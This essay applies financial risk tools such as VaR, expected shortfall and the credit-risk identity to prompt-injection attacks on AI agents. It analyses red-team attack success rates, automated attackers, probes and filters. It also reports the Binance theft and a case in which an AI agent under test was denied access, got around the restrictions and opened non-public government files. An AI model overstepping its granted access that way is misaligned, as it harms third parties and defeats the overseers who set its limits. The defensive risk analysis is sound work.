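| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
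| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 5, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The formula is too high in every row, although rounding explains some of the smaller gaps. Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and at that rate the formula gives the published figure of 1.0%. For Opus 5 on the 28 scenarios, any rate that rounds to 0.2% gives at least 2.2%, so a small gap remains. The gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts are much too large to come from rounding.

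### Why the formula is too high

The main reason is that some test cases are much easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has succeeded on an easy case, further successes there don't count, and extra attempts achieve nothing on a case where every attack fails.

Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 shows this. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. If each attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. All the successes were in one scenario, which implies a success rate of about 7.5% there. Differences between scenarios may not fully explain this cluster, because an attacker that repeats whatever has just worked would also produce one.

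In mathematical terms, let p_i be the chance that one attempt succeeds in case i, and let p be the average of these chances. Then

average of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal for k = 1, and for larger k they are equal only if all cases are alike.

The two published rates aren't enough to estimate the differences between cases and extrapolate to more attempts. The last two columns of the next table show two invented sets of test cases that both fit the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. In set A, an attempt succeeds 14% of the time in 22% of the cases and never in the rest. In set B, it succeeds 16.5% of the time in 17% of the cases and 0.35% of the time in the rest.

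| Attempts | Published | All cases alike | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% | 19.7% | 20.1% |
| 200 | not published | 99.8% | 22% | 59% |

A company that expects persistent attackers needs a test with as many attempts as those attackers will make. It also needs to know whether its deployment resembles the vulnerable cases. In set A, a series of 15 attempts succeeds about 90% of the time in a vulnerable case and never in the others, so the 20% average doesn't describe any case in the set.

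### One model, many success rates

The Opus 4.6 system card contains two very different attack success rates. Without extra safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases on a graphical interface and in none in a coding setting. Differences between the attackers may explain as much of this gap as differences between the settings. Gray Swan had just strengthened the attacker for the graphical test because the older one no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a reasoning stage before the model acts. The older attacker also scored zero against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking.

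The 37-scenario benchmark gives better evidence of a difference between settings because all its attacks came from the same series of competitions. Attackers given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time on graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. The overall figure of 1.0% would be misleading for the retailer's customer-service agent, which uses tools but no graphical interface.

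The comparison between models depends on the test too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but this comparison doesn't give a company an absolute attack success rate to use in a loss calculation.

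### Why a fixed set of attacks can flatter a model

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks is cheap to repeat and treats every model alike. Its weakness is that people wrote the attacks before the new model existed. A developer can make the model resist the known patterns, while a real attacker can study the new model and write something else. When Gray Swan and its partners added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, the rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts went from 2.0% to 4.8%. (The later test also passed some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not account for the entire increase.)

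Anthropic notes that models which took part in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. It therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but every rate in it comes from attacks written for other models, so an attacker who works directly on one of the reported models would probably succeed more often.

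Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more diverse attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended thinking. The last column shows that share when probes also inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

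| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker but considerably less safe against the stronger one. Anyone who chose between them based on the original results would have picked the model that looked less safe against the stronger attacker.

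Anthropic treats the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks. Gray Swan optimized it on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target in such detail and risks detection with every attempt. These are good reasons not to put 90.93% into the retailer's loss table. But they don't justify using 2.68% either, because the original attacker had the same advantages and a better-trained one raised the rate more than thirtyfold.

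The probes cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, yet the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. That reduction makes almost no difference when the attacker has 200 attempts and needs only one success. The same reduction would help a great deal if the retailer could stop the attacker after two or three attempts.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which combine the probes with a filter on the agent's actions, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 web-browsing scenarios. By the rule of three, this is still compatible with success in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios. That bound applies only to attackers like those in the test, professional testers who had developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If the layers failed independently and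 each missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. But an adaptive attacker would look for attacks that get past both, and the combined rate for those could be much higher.

### When a defense changes the attack

The coding results for Fable 5.1 also show that a safeguard against one risk can increase another. A filter against dangerous hacking requests passes suspicious ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the original attacker, the older model handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the filter chose which requests went where and may have passed on the more potent attacks. But a company that had measured Fable 5.1 alone would have missed nearly all the risk in the product it was using.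 On the Gray Swan benchmark, passing requests to the older model made no noticeable difference.

Finance has a related problem, which the economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin named endogenous risk. It arises from the behavior of the people in a system, including their reactions to risk itself. When many banks limit their VaR and prices become more volatile, their VaR figures rise together, so they all have to sell, which lowers prices and increases volatility further. One of Danielsson and Shin's examples is the stock market crash of October 1987, when institutions following similar protective strategies sold because prices had fallen. A model fitted to calmer days underestimates such losses because it leaves out how people react when conditions change.

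The parallel with attackers is close, but the banks don't want to harm each other, and their sales do damage only because so many sell at once. A single attacker can look for the weakest point and target it. In Nagaraj and Lee's theoretical model, better detection shifts a fixed amount of attacker effort toward irreversible harm, which detection comes too late to prevent.

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts a month against the retailer's agent and can target refunds or customer records. The attacker keeps the $500 from a refund. Stolen records can be sold for $10,000, but the leak costs the retailer $200,000.

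| | Refund | Leak of records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 0.05% |
| Attacker's average gain per attempt | $10 | $5 |
| Retailer's average loss per attempt | $10 | $100 |

The attacker targets refunds, and the retailer loses $10,000 a month. The retailer installs a filter that reduces the success rate of refund attacks to 0.5%. Refunds now bring in $2.50 per attempt, so the attacker switches to leaks. Successful attacks fall from 20 a month to one every two months, but the expected loss rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a month. A risk estimate based on last month's attacks would have shown the filter saving $7,500 a month.

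The retailer should still protect the refund tool. But the value of a filter depends on what the attacker can do instead, and the retailer should work that out before installing it.

### Stating the rate for a given effort

The simplest way to allow for attackers is to report a success rate together with the effort behind it, as system cards do when they give results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. To turn such rates into a monthly probability, the retailer has to weight them:

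P(success) = Σ_k w_k · p(k)

Here p(k) is the success rate of an attacker with k attempts, and w_k is the probability that such an attacker turns up during the month. For simplicity, the formula allows at most one attacker a month. If there is a 10% chance of an attacker with 200 attempts and no chance of any other, the monthly probability is 2.2% with set A and 5.9% with set B.

This approach needs tests at realistic levels of effort and some idea of how many attempts an attacker will get. The retailer has some control over the second. Suppose each attempt succeeds 14% of the time and the retailer blocks the attacker after 30% of failed attempts. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

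0.14 / (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.30) ≈ 35%

Without blocking, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would approach 100% as the attempts continued. Blocking an account lowers that chance, but an attacker who can open ten accounts, each with the same chance of success, raises it back to almost 99%. The retailer therefore has to count attempts per attacker, but it can usually see only attempts per account.

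The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. Both versions of Shade made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 5, but one succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and the other in 90.93%. Skill has no natural unit, and a rate measured against this year's best attacker will become outdated as attackers improve. The weights w_k are even harder to estimate, because the retailer may have seen very few serious attackers and has no record of those who succeeded undetected.

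### Modeling the attacker's choice

Another approach is to predict what attackers will do from what they stand to gain. In game theory, each player chooses the best action given what the others do. The retailer chooses its defenses, and the attacker then picks the target with the highest value of

(chance of success × gain from success) − cost of the attempt

or stays away if no target has a positive value.

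In the example with the new filter, the attacker made a fixed number of attempts. Now suppose each attempt costs $4 in computing, accounts and the risk of getting caught. Refunds bring in an average of $2.50 per attempt, so they are no longer worth pursuing, but leaks bring in $5, for a profit of $1. If the retailer can reduce the success rate for leaks from 0.05% to 0.03%, leaks bring in only $3 and the attacker gives up. The expected loss from this attacker drops from $100,000 a month to zero, although the success rate fell by only two fifths. The retailer can use this calculation to decide where to spend money, which it couldn't do with the success rate alone.

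But if an attempt really costs $2, leaks are still profitable at the lower success rate, and the retailer's expected loss is $60,000 a month. A small error in estimating the attacker's cost can therefore change the forecast from no attacks to 1,000, and the retailer has little information about that cost. The model also works less well for people who attack out of anger or curiosity, or on behalf of a government, because their gain isn't mainly money.

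The cost of attacking one company may also depend on others, because most of the work can go into finding an attack that then costs little to reuse. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarizes it. If an attack costs $20,000 to develop and brings in $1,000 from each deployment, it must work on more than 20 deployments to be profitable. Nagaraj and Lee analyze the case in which the attacker's prize grows with the number of agents that share a model while the cost stays the same. They find that the shared model becomes more attractive to attack as more companies use it. A retailer that looked only at its own payment limits and records would underestimate the attacker's incentive.

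### Taking a worst case with a penalty

A company that can't estimate which attackers will come might prefer to plan for the worst. Without some restriction, though, the worst case is an attacker who always succeeds, which says nothing about how to choose between defenses. A compromise is to consider several models of the attacker and subtract a penalty from those that would require an expensive attack:

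ρ(L) = max_Q { E_Q[L] − c(Q) }

Q is one model of the attacker, E_Q[L] is the expected loss under that model, and c(Q) is the penalty for that model. In this invented example, the penalty is the attacker's cost.

| Attacker model | Expected monthly loss | Penalty | Loss minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate attack | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 |
| Persistent customer | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
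| Organized group | $300,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |

Subtracting the attacking group's $250,000 in expenses from the retailer's $300,000 loss gives $50,000. If someone publishes a tool that reduces the group's expenses to $50,000, the result rises to $250,000, even though the agent is the same and no incident has occurred. This is useful because a record of past losses would not show the change yet. But the subtraction is just a way to give less weight to attacks that seem less likely because they are expensive, so the result isn't an amount that anyone expects to lose.

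The method needs a list of attacker models, an expected loss for each, and a penalty for each attack. It works without probabilities for the attackers, but it gives no weight to any attacker missing from the list, and an error in the largest penalty can determine the whole result.

Nagaraj and Lee use a worst case over alternative models in their mathematical treatment of agents, and prove that it coincides with a measure known in finance as the entropic risk measure. In its basic form, for a single period, this is

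ρ_θ(L) = (1/θ) ln E_P[exp(θL)]

P is a reference distribution of losses, perhaps the retailer's best estimate, and θ sets how cautious the measure is. The formula takes the maximum over all distributions that P allows, so nobody has to list the attacker models. The penalty is 1/θ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a distribution departs from P.

Suppose P gives a 1% chance of losing $200,000 and a 99% chance of losing nothing, and 1/θ is $50,000. The average loss is $2,000, and the entropic measure is about $21,500. If the possible loss is $1 million, the average is $10,000 and the measure is about $770,000. Making this loss ten times less likely lowers the measure only to about $655,000, so the size of the largest loss matters much more than its estimated probability. This seems sensible for an agent under attack, because an attacker can change the probability more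 easily than the size of the loss.

The result is infinite if the loss distribution has a long enough tail. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the worst-case problem has a finite answer only if prevention cuts off the largest losses, so the retailer would have to put a hard limit on what its tools can do before the measure was useful.

The entropic penalty has a further weakness when the danger comes from attackers, because it measures statistical distance, which can be very different from how hard an attack is to carry out. A wording that anyone can copy may turn a one-in-a-thousand event into a near certainty, yet the formula penalizes this heavily as a large departure from P. Someone still has to choose θ, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their numerical values as illustrative and leave calibration to real data as an open problem. The worst case also can't include an event that has zero probability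 under P, because the penalty would be infinite. If the retailer's reference distribution leaves out a leak through warranty forms, the worst case will too.

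## How tool and data access turns a bad output into a loss

An attack success rate gives the probability of a bad output, but the cost of that output depends on what the surrounding software lets the agent do. Suppose the model follows instructions planted in a warranty form. The table uses invented figures to show what this failure might cost in five deployments of the same model.

| What the agent can do | What happens when the model follows the text | Loss |
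|---|---|---|
| Read made-up records in a test | The software rejects the tool call | $0 |
| Draft replies for an employee to send | The employee deletes the odd draft | a few minutes' work |
| Issue refunds of up to $500 | A stranger receives a refund | $500 |
| Read customer records and email any address | 1,000 records go to an outsider | $200,000 |
| Delete orders that have no backup | The retailer can't fill a week's orders | $600,000 |

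The model's failure rate could be the same in every row. A developer can publish that rate, but only the company that deploys the model can fill in the last column. Tools can be far more dangerous together than apart, as the retailer's record lookup and email are, so Google slightly oversimplifies when it describes the severity of a wrong action as directly proportional to the agent's capabilities.

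Nagaraj and Lee contrast this with the models that banks use to assess borrowers. Those models produce estimates, which someone usually has time to review before any money is lost. An agent's output is already an action. They therefore suggest that companies keep a register of their agents and rank each one by how many steps it takes between human checks, how far its actions can be undone, and how much it can affect. An agent that makes irreversible payments would rank above one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model.

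### The credit-risk identity

Banks already separate the chance of a bad event from its cost. For a loan, the expected loss is

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default covers a stated period. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe when it defaults, and loss given default is the share of that amount the bank won't recover.

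Suppose a company has a credit line of $1 million and has drawn $600,000. Companies in trouble tend to borrow more while they can, so the bank assumes that this one would draw half of the remaining $400,000 before defaulting. The exposure at default is then $800,000. With a 2% probability of default and a 40% recovery rate, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.60 × $800,000, or $9,600. The share of unused credit that the bank assumes would be drawn, here 50%, is called the credit conversion factor. It has a close counterpart in agents, which often hold permissions they don't normally use.

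### Expected harm from an agent

Nagaraj and Lee adapt the identity to a single bounded task, such as one customer conversation:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

For the probability, they use

1 − (1 − h)^T

Here h is the chance that any one consequential step is harmful, and T is the number of such steps before a human checks the work. This is the earlier formula for repeated runs, applied to the steps within one run. With h = 1%, the probability of at least one harmful step is 1% for T = 1, 9.6% for T = 10 and 63% for T = 100. Doubling the number of steps always less than doubles this probability, so the growth is slower than linear, although Nagaraj and Lee describe it as faster. The formula assumes that steps are independent, but planted text breaks this assumption because it stays in the agent's working text and can affect every later step.

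Severity is the size of the harm, reduced by what the company can undo:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

ψ = P(detected in time) × P(undone, if detected in time)

The recoverable share ψ corresponds to a bank's recovery rate. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee call blast radius, is the number of records, accounts or dollars that the agent's permissions let it affect. Reach corresponds to exposure at default.

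For the retailer's refund agent, suppose a conversation has five consequential tool calls, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a run of wrong refunds. The probability of a harmful action is then about five in a million. The agent can issue eight refunds of $500 before the payment system stops it. The retailer notices two thirds of wrong refunds in time and can reverse three quarters of those, so ψ is 50% and each wrong refund costs $250 on average. With these invented numbers, the expected harm is

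0.000005 × $250 × 8 = $0.01

One cent per conversation comes to $200 a month, close to the $198 that wrong refunds contribute to the average in the retailer's loss table. Pricing individual agent runs would require a per-run figure like this one. The split between magnitude and reach is partly a matter of choice. The retailer could treat all eight refunds as a single harm of $4,000, as long as it didn't multiply by eight again.

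If the retailer raised the refund limit to $5,000, the formula would give ten cents per conversation, even with the same model. But this figure leaves out the additional attackers that the higher limit would probably attract.

### Why averages of the factors give the wrong answer

In the refund calculation, each factor has a single value. In practice they vary from one conversation to the next, and it is tempting to average each factor separately and multiply the averages. For two varying quantities X and Y, though,

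average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when high values of X tend to occur with high values of Y. Nagaraj and Lee expect a positive covariance during an attack, because the attacker makes harmful actions more likely, hides them and gains access to more systems at the same time. Banks face a similar problem, called wrong-way risk, in which a trading partner may owe the bank most when the partner is least able to pay.

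A second invented example shows how large the error can be. This time, one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and we assume a higher failure rate for the agent than in the first example to make the numbers easier to read.

| | Ordinary conversation | Attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 99.9% | 0.1% | |
| Probability of a harmful action | 0.01% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Share of the loss that can't be undone | 25% | 90% | 25.1% |
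| Amount within reach | $500 | $4,000 | $503.50 |
| Expected loss per conversation | $0.0125 | $360 | $0.37 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 2.5 cents per conversation, or about $500 a month. The correct average is 37 cents, or about $7,450 a month, 15 times as much. Attacks cause 97% of the expected loss but are so rare that they barely change the average reach or the average share that can't be undone.

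Nagaraj and Lee found a smaller gap in a simulation of 500,000 tasks with 12 steps each, 3% of them under attack. An attack raised the chance of a financially harmful action from 0.4% to 18% per step, cut the recoverable share from 85% to 25% and multiplied the reach by 2.5. Multiplying the averages gave a loss of $838 per task, while the true average was $1,775. They chose these parameters for illustration, so neither this factor of 2.1 nor the factor of 15 above is a measurement. The error is much larger for the worst outcomes. Only one task in 1,000 lost more than $373,084, and 98% of the worst 1% of tasks were under attack.

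An attacker's choice of target has a similar effect across deployments. Suppose a company runs ten agents, nine that can pay out up to $1,000 each and one that can pay out $100,000, so their average reach is $10,900. If attackers make 100 attempts a month and 1% succeed, the company can expect one successful attack a month. The expected monthly loss is $10,900 if the attempts are spread evenly, but rises to $100,000 if they all target the agent with the highest limit, even though no agent has become easier to attack.

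For accidental failures, the dependence can have the opposite sign. A company may give its most powerful agents the strictest checks, so that those agents fail less often than the others. The product of the averages would then be too high.

Unused permissions make reach hard to measure. Suppose the retailer's developers gave the agent access to an archive of supplier contracts during a trial and never removed it. Customers don't ask about supplier contracts, so the logs show no use of the archive, but an attacker who discovers it will use it. Nagaraj and Lee propose a "capability conversion factor" for such permissions, modeled on the conversion factor for undrawn credit. The retailer should measure reach from the permissions in force, because the logs show only the permissions that ordinary use required.

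An analyst can avoid the error by calculating the expected loss separately for ordinary use and for each kind of attack, then weighting each result by the probability of that case. This does not make the probability of an attack any easier to estimate.

### What can be undone and what can be priced

The retailer can often reverse a wrong refund to a bank card if it notices within a day or two. If the agent issues the same $500 as a gift card code, a thief can spend it within minutes. How reversible a loss is therefore depends on how the tool works and how quickly someone notices, as well as on the kind of harm. An attacker can also make a loss harder to reverse by deleting logs or acting when nobody is watching.

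Leaked records are different because nobody can make an outsider forget them or prove that no copy remains, so ψ is zero for this harm. Detecting a leak in progress can still limit the damage. If the agent sends 50 records per email and the retailer stops it after five emails, 250 customers are affected instead of 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a financial reserve can't compensate for the loss of the records that did leak.

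Nagaraj and Lee recommend keeping money and exposed records separate, which the retailer could do by applying the identity to each kind of harm. Based on its loss table, the retailer expects 0.011 leaks a month. If each leak exposes 1,000 records, it could report an expected $200 in wrong refunds and 11 leaked records.

Converting those records into money requires deciding whose losses count. The $200,000 covers only the retailer's own costs. If a customer's new address reaches a violent former partner, the figure doesn't include the harm to that customer, and there is no market price from which to estimate it.

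### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes how the hackers prepared, based on Binance's initial report. In June, a tampered installation file infected the computer of an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets. Binance noticed the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, they used a fake job interview to infect another employee's computer.

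On October 20, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. On one of those computers, they found a permission to deploy containers, packages of software that run on a company's servers. Nine days later, they deployed a container and ran the script that started the theft.

The AI tool's role in the attack was thus over before any money moved. It led to the wallets through the engineers' computers, the deployment permission and the service that approves transactions. The attackers didn't need the wallets' secret keys. Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals, as the security specialist Goncalo Magalhaes points out in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). An agent's reach has to include whatever an attacker can get to from it, because someone who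 counted only direct access to money could have concluded that this tool had no reach.

Counting everything the company holds, on the other hand, overstates the amount at risk. Khaleej Times' *Crypto exchange Binance freezes assets after $6.3 billion security breach* (2026) puts the assets in Binance's custody at about $162.8 billion, based on its 2025 annual report. The thieves took about 4% of that by emptying "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet. Exchanges can keep other assets in offline wallets.

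The theft also shows how little time there can be to undo a loss. According to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*, 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets in four minutes, and the attackers could still move some funds after Binance had halted withdrawals. Much of the recovery depended on other companies that issue digital coins and can freeze them. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion, and Circle froze more than $800 million. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. The analytics firm TRM Labs estimated that $2.4 billion had already moved to where no issuer could freeze it, according to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist*.

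By November 3, Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted. If it recovers all of this, ψ will be about 45% and the remaining loss about $3.5 billion. Binance also announced that it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, but The Block's *Binance* explains that the exchange used its own funds, so the replenishment moved the loss from customers to the company without reducing it.

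The stolen assets had market prices, so the direct loss was measurable within hours. The wider effects were harder to isolate. Bitcoin was down 5.9% a week later, but American shares had fallen 4.7% over the same period, and The Block attributes most of bitcoin's decline to the broader market.

Estimating how much of the loss the AI tool caused is even harder. On October 30, The National reported that there was no evidence AI had been used, so a loss database entry written that day would have recorded an ordinary laptop compromise. Even with Binance's later account, nobody can tell whether the attackers would have reached the engineers' computers without the tool.

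The theft also doesn't give a usable probability, because the attempts weren't independent. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, which would make the theft one success in 58 attempts, or 1.7%. But even the infection that Binance caught in June gave the attackers information about the wallet team.

### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems behind a public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Nobody had attacked the agent. OpenAI was testing it internally and had asked it to research public spending on medicines. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was denied some of the information it requested. It got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

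A test normally belongs in the first row of the table of deployments, where a failure causes no loss. This one gave the agent access to the live internet, so the agent's mistakes could affect other people's computers. The agent also went beyond the access it was given, so a list of its permissions would have understated its reach. Severity therefore depends on the model as well as the deployment. A less capable model with the same internet access might have been unable to get past the portal's defenses, and a better-behaved one would have stopped when it was denied access.

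OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, after 54 days, and notified the Australian government 30 days after that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had missed it. If the agent had copied personal records and passed them on, OpenAI would have discovered the breach too late to contain the leak. The harm was limited mainly by what the portal contained. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal held no individual health or financial data, and that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names.

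The evidence so far shows no personal records exposed in the Medicare breach, so a measure that counts exposed records would score it zero. Cyprus Mail lists it alongside the 2022 breach of the insurer Medibank, which exposed the data of about 9.7 million people. Yet Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable", and the government set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. The government objected to the intrusion itself and to the 84 days OpenAI took to report it, and neither has an agreed monetary value.

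Some of the costs are measurable, such as the hours officials spend on the investigation. But Australian agencies bear those costs, whereas Binance bore the direct loss from its own breach. OpenAI could leave the agencies' costs out of its loss distribution unless it expected to pay compensation or a fine.

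## Computing value-at-risk and expected shortfall for a deployment

The expected-harm formula gives the retailer an average loss but doesn't show how bad a year could be. The monthly loss table needed only six rows, but a year has far more combinations of incidents and costs, so analysts usually simulate the losses.

### Simulating a year

To simulate one year, a computer draws the number of incidents at random, draws a type and a cost for each one, and adds up the costs. The retailer expects 0.11 serious incidents a month, or 1.32 a year. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a 27% chance of no incidents, a 35% chance of one, a 23% chance of two and a 15% chance of more. If the computer draws two incidents, a run of wrong refunds costing $2,000 and a leak costing $200,000, the loss for that simulated year is $202,000.

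The computer repeats this 10,000 times and sorts the totals. The 95% VaR is the 9,500th smallest total, and the 95% ES is the average of the 500 largest. This example is simple enough to solve without simulation, so the table shows the exact values, which a very long simulation would approach.

| | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $2,398 | $28,776 |
| 95% VaR | $2,000 | $202,000 |
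| 95% ES | $45,960 | about $238,000 |
| 99% VaR | $200,000 | $208,000 |
| 99% ES | $202,360 | about $371,000 |

The average loss for the year is twelve times the average for the month, but the other measures don't grow in proportion. The 95% VaR is about a hundred times as large for the year, because a leak happens in about 1% of months but 12% of years. The 99% VaR hardly changes. No fixed factor converts a monthly VaR into a yearly one, so the retailer has to run the simulation for the period it cares about.

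The assumed distribution of leak costs matters even more. Suppose 95% of leaks cost $100,000 and 5% cost $2.1 million. The average leak still costs $200,000, so the average yearly loss stays the same. The 99% VaR falls slightly, from $208,000 to $202,000, but the 99% ES rises from $371,000 to about $1.47 million. A few dozen past leaks might include one or two $2.1 million leaks or none, so an analyst could easily choose either set of costs.

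There is little evidence on how often agents cause losses or how large those losses are. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses records of cyber, software and AI incidents to judge how large losses might be, but treats none of them as direct evidence of how often agents cause insurance claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that rare, severe events could come to dominate the expected loss as companies use AI for more consequential work. If so, a severity distribution fitted to today's incidents would understate future losses. Running the simulation a million times instead of 10,000 would reduce random error, but it wouldn't make the estimates of frequency or severity more accurate.

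### Simulating from an analyst's ranges

When there are no data, an analyst can estimate a lowest, most likely and highest value for each input. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) does this for an attack in which criminals tamper with hiring data so that an AI system favors men. The example assumes between 1 and 10 attacks a year, most likely 5. An attack succeeds if the attacker's capability exceeds the system's resistance, which it nearly always does with the ranges in the example. A successful attack costs between $1,000 and $8,000 in lost productivity, most likely $4,000, and has roughly an 80% chance of leading to a fine or judgment of between $4,000 and $14,000, most likely $8,000.

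In 1,000 simulated years, the average loss was $55,884. The PERT formula, which Enríquez mentions as a simple alternative to simulation, gives almost the same answer. It averages the minimum, most likely and maximum values, counting the most likely one four times. This gives 5.2 attacks a year at about $10,800 each, or about $56,000 a year. The simulation is useful mainly for showing the spread around this average, and that spread depends entirely on the input ranges. With these inputs, no year could cost more than $220,000.

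Enríquez reports a 95% VaR of $81,589, although 10% of the simulated years had losses above $87,879. The VaR is below the 90th percentile because Enríquez removed the lowest and highest tenths of the results before calculating it. The 95th percentile of the remaining results is the 86th percentile of the full set, so losses would exceed this VaR in about one year in seven instead of one in twenty. Enríquez removed the extremes because the distribution was unstable there. Extreme percentiles from 1,000 runs are noisy, but the solution is to run more simulations and keep the largest losses, which VaR is meant to describe.

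A simulation can also omit the most important loss. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) calculates a VaR for companies that use language models to help handle security alerts. It draws 10,000 sets of inputs for each configuration, but assumes that staff notice every wrong answer and redo the work. Its VaR therefore measures the risk that the model saves less money than the company hoped, and excludes the cost of an intruder who gets in because the model dismissed a real alert. The paper does provide a way to check how much this omission matters, by dividing the net savings by the cost of one undetected error. If a company saves $300,000 a year and a missed intrusion costs $3 million, one extra missed intrusion every ten years would cancel the savings.

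### From attack tests to dollars

*Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (2025) replaces one of these guesses with test results. Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings built a question-answering service around a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and connected it to 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. For each question, the service looked up related lines and added them to the model's prompt. It was simpler than the retailer's agent because it could disclose data but couldn't send email or move money.

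They attacked the service with Garak, an automated testing tool, using five types of attack:

- requests for personal data
- hidden instructions in retrieved text
- direct prompt injection
- prompts written by a second model
- attempts to make the model repeat given text (divergence)

They then repeated the attacks with each of three controls. Access control stopped the service from retrieving the sensitive lines. Redaction used Microsoft's Presidio software to find and replace personal details in retrieved text. Guardrails, from NVIDIA's NeMo software, checked the finished answer against a set of rules. The table shows the number of successful attacks.

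| Attack | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Hidden instructions | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Direct prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Prompts from a second model | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |

To turn the counts into probabilities, Moulton and colleagues used Laplace's rule of succession:

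P(success) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here s is the number of successes in n attempts. The rule avoids an estimate of exactly zero, so 0 successes in 50 attempts give 1/52, or 1.9%.

They assumed that the cost of a successful attack follows a triangular distribution, whose density rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one and then falls linearly to the highest. For a leak of personal data, these values were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, based on published breach costs. They ran 10,000 simulations, each time drawing at random whether the attack succeeded and, if so, how much it cost.

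The total expected loss from the five attacks was $313,712 without controls and $18,966 with access control. Moulton and colleagues divided each control's savings by an assumed cost of $30,000 and called the result the return on control. Access control returned $9.83 in savings for each dollar spent.

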